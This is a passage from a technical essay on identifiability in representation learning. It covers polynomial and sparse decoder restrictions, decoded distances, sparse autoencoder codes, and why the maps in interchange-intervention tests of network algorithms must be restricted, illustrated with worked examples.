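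In experiments on images of two to four balls, the average correlation between true and learnt positions was between 0.975 and 0.994 when each change moved one ball horizontally or vertically. It fell to between 0.71 and 0.87 when each change affected two coordinates. Using every possible pair of coordinates raised it to between 0.86 and 0.93, because overlapping pairs help to isolate the coordinate they share.

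The method also depends on having enough changes in the training data. On synthetic data with 20 normally distributed coordinates, the correlation was 0.99 when training included all 20 changes for each example and 0.88 when it included only one.

### Restrictions on the decoder

We can instead limit which functions the decoder computes. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) mentions a 2023 result by Ahuja and colleagues for polynomial decoders, and notes that most results of this kind identify the latent variables only up to an affine map.

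The saddle-shaped sheet shows why. Suppose every output must be a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the code. The first two outputs are u and v, so both must be polynomials in any new code. The third output is their product, so its degree is the sum of their degrees, which is at most 2 only if u and v both have degree 1. The old code is therefore an affine function of the new one. The limit on the degree is essential, because the nonlinear code (u + v³, v) also has a polynomial decoder, but its third output has degree 4.

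We can also assume that each output depends on only a few coordinates. Moran and colleagues' sparse VAE makes this assumption, which suits data such as film ratings, where each film belongs to only a few genres. On the saddle, suppose we know that the first output depends only on one coordinate and the second only on the other. Then u must be a function of one new coordinate and v a function of the other, so we can only reorder the coordinates or transform each one separately.

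Minimising the number of dependencies may not be enough to identify the factors. Suppose u and v both lie between 1 and 10, and the outputs are u, v and uv. The decoder for the code (u, v) has four dependencies, one each for u and v and two for uv. The decoder for (uv, v) also has four, because uv depends on one coordinate and u on two. We can break the tie by also observing u² and v². The true code then has six dependencies. In any other code with six or fewer, at most one of the five outputs can depend on both coordinates. This output cannot be u or v, because u² or v² would then depend on both coordinates too, so u and v each depend on only one. Several outputs that depend on the same single factor therefore help to identify that factor.

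### Which assumptions we can check

In the table, "partly" means that the data can contradict an assumption but cannot confirm it.

| Assumption | Relabellings that remain | Can we check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, fixed Gaussian codes | Rotations and reflections | Partly, because the noise-free data must be Gaussian |
| Linear decoder, independent non-Gaussian codes | Reordering and rescaling | Partly, because no linear code may be independent |
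| Triangular increasing decoder, fixed distribution | None | No, because the order of the variables is a choice |
| Independent coordinates for each observed label | Usually reordering and changes to single coordinates | Partly, because no single code may be independent for every label |
| Known dynamics | Maps that commute with every mechanism | Partly, because predictions may fail |
| Pairs that differ in one factor | Reordering, rescaling and shifts | Yes, if an experimenter controls the factors directly; otherwise partly |
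| Polynomial decoder of limited degree | Usually affine maps | Partly, because no such polynomial may fit |
| Several outputs for each single factor | Reordering and changes to single coordinates | Partly, because no such decoder may fit |

A model can fit perfectly even when its assumption is false. Suppose the true code for the moving points on the line is the cubed code, and the true mechanism multiplies it by 8. A researcher who assumes doubling will recover the plain code and predict every observation correctly. Every run will produce the same wrong code, apart from the choice of units. An experimenter who moves the balls by hand has better evidence, because that evidence comes from outside the fitted model.

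### Conclusions that do not need a unique code

Some conclusions are the same under every relabelling that the assumptions still allow, as with the two laboratories in the first section. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a computation on the code a task, and call the task identifiable if its result is the same under all of these relabellings.

For example, suppose a researcher encodes the points (1, 2) and (3, 6) on the line y = 2x, averages the codes and decodes the average. If each code is the point's first coordinate, the codes are 1 and 3, and the result is (2, 4). If each code is the cube of that coordinate, the codes are 1 and 27, and their average of 14 decodes to about (2.41, 4.82). The task is therefore not identifiable if the assumptions allow cubing. It is identifiable if they allow only affine maps, because an affine map sends the average of two codes to the average of their new codes,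 which decodes to the same point.

An affine map between codes also doesn't affect the predictions of a linear classifier fitted without a penalty, because we can rewrite any linear rule for one code as a linear rule for the other. It can change the result of setting a coordinate to zero, because a shift moves the zero point and a linear map can change what the coordinate measures.

Different relabellings are harmless for other tasks. Xi and Bloem-Reddy discuss a test of whether x₁ causes x₂ or the reverse. Suppose the model's coordinates represent independent disturbances to the two variables. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ is independent of the second disturbance. Cubing that disturbance doesn't affect the independence, so recovering each coordinate up to a function of itself is enough for this test. A rotation could mix the two disturbances and change the result.

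### Testing distances measured through the decoder

The length of the shortest decoded path between two codes stays the same under every smooth relabelling. Syrota and colleagues tested whether such distances also vary less between real training runs. For each of two data sets, they trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by the mean distance.

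The models trained on three classes of handwritten digits had two latent coordinates and one-to-one decoders, as the theorem requires. The models trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, had 64 latent coordinates and ordinary decoders, which might give two codes the same output. On both data sets, the decoded distances varied less on average than straight-line distances in the latent space.

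Syrota and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that decoded distances vary less, and reported p-values of 1.00 as strong evidence for it. A high p-value means only that there was no evidence against the null hypothesis. But the t-statistics, −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces, support their conclusion, because with the opposite null hypothesis the p-values would have been close to 0. Those p-values would probably overstate the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models.

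Computing each of these distances requires a search for the shortest path, and Syrota and colleagues also trained an ensemble of eight decoders to account for uncertainty. The result also depends on how we measure distance between data points. If we compare images pixel by pixel, a change of lighting can count for more than a change of expression. Straight-line distances take less computation, but they can be identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat, and the saddle-shaped sheet is curved.

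### Whether later layers fix the code

The activations of a trained network seem to avoid this non-uniqueness because the later layers that take them as input are fixed. Let a be a vector of activations, and let r be the function that the remaining layers compute. If we replace a with h(a) without changing r, the output becomes r(h(a)), which usually differs from r(a). In an autoencoder, by contrast, we can change the decoder to undo h, so the output stays the same.

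This is a good argument that the activations are not arbitrary within one network, but an SAE's code for them need not be unique. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the codes (4, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both decode to (4, 4). The later layers receive the same vector in either case, so their output cannot show which code is right.

The weights of the later layers can provide some evidence about which code to prefer. Suppose every unit in the next layer takes input from either the first activation or the second, but not both. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give a simpler account of how the network uses the vector, because changing the coefficient of either one affects only one group of units, while changing the coefficient of the third atom affects both. This is an argument from simplicity, and the other code still predicts the network's output correctly.

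The argument is also weaker for retrained networks, whose later layers change too. If the next layer multiplies the activations a by a matrix W, we can replace a with Aa and W with WA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A without changing the product. But these linear maps are a much smaller set than all homeomorphisms. Suppose two networks end in a linear layer and give the same scores for every input, so that Wf(x) = W′f′(x). If the columns of W′ are linearly independent, then f′(x) is a fixed matrix times f(x), by the same algebra as for linear decoders.

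### From linear recovery to sparse coding

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks can recover the factors behind the data. Suppose factors z generate the data x = g(z), and a network computes the activations y = f(x). In their account, training first makes the combined map f∘g linear, so y = Φz for some matrix Φ. Sparse coding then recovers z from y, up to the order and scale of the factors. If both steps work, an SAE needs to undo only a linear mixture, even if g is nonlinear.

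The first step relies on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which covers a continuous encoder followed by a linear classifier that together reach the lowest possible value of the usual classification loss. Training may not reach that minimum in practice. The theorem also applies to the layer that feeds the classifier, but researchers often train SAEs on a network's middle layers.

The theorem also makes different assumptions about the factors than the second step does. It assumes that they lie on a sphere and are equal in number to the activations, whereas the second step assumes that they are sparse, lie in ordinary space, and outnumber the activations. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge these differences and also note that a factor such as an object's orientation may form a ring that doesn't fit a linear code.

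They also offer direct evidence of linearity. In the vision model ViT-B/16, adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave approximately the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than the baseline for activations but not for raw pixels. This supports additivity for separate objects, but ten examples are weak evidence that it holds for the thousands of factors an SAE might need to recover.

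Simple addition also fails to distinguish some combinations. The vectors for blue, triangle, red and square have the same sum whether a picture shows a blue triangle and a red square or a blue square and a red triangle. A network that can tell these pictures apart must represent something else, such as which colour belongs to which shape. Klindt and colleagues list this as an open problem.

For the second step, they rely on the sparse recovery theorems discussed earlier and suggest that weak SAE encoders may explain why retrained SAEs differ. Results with the multistep encoder from the previous section support this explanation on synthetic data but not on Pythia.

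Since nobody knows the true factors in a real network, Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability scores to judge whether a code has recovered them. They assume that true factors are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. Sparse codes do seem easier to interpret. In one study they cite, sparse coding of word vectors raised precision on an interpretability task from 46% to 92%. But the nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes is as easy to interpret as the true six-atom one, so a code can score high without having the right factors.

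### Why the map must be restricted

Researchers can also test a proposed code by swapping part of it between two inputs. They map the activations to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, replace one variable with its value from another input, map the result back to activations and run the remaining layers. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the network appears to use that variable. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests become trivial when the map can be any nonlinear function.

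For example, suppose a network reads two bits, p and q, and outputs 1 if they differ. One of its layers has a single activation with four possible values. Algorithm A stores p and q at this layer and compares them later. Algorithm B compares them before this layer, where it stores the result and q.

| Activation | Input (p, q) | Output | Variables in A | Variables in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
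| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Replacing the first variable for input (0, 0) with its value from (0, 1) leaves the variables at (0, 0) under A, so the activation stays at 0 and the output is 0, as A predicts. Under B, the same swap changes the variables to (1, 0), which corresponds to activation 2 and output 1, as B predicts. Both algorithms pass this and every other swap, because every combination of variables corresponds to an input that the network already handles correctly. The test therefore confirms only that the network gives the right outputs, which both algorithms explain equally well.

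If we allowed only linear maps, both algorithms would fail, because a linear map can't turn a single activation into two variables that we can change separately. With this restriction, an algorithm is much less likely to pass by accident. But a failure could mean either that the network doesn't use the variables or that it stores them nonlinearly. To tell these apart, we would need independent evidence that the network represents its variables linearly. The first step of Klindt and colleagues' argument is supposed to provide that evidence.
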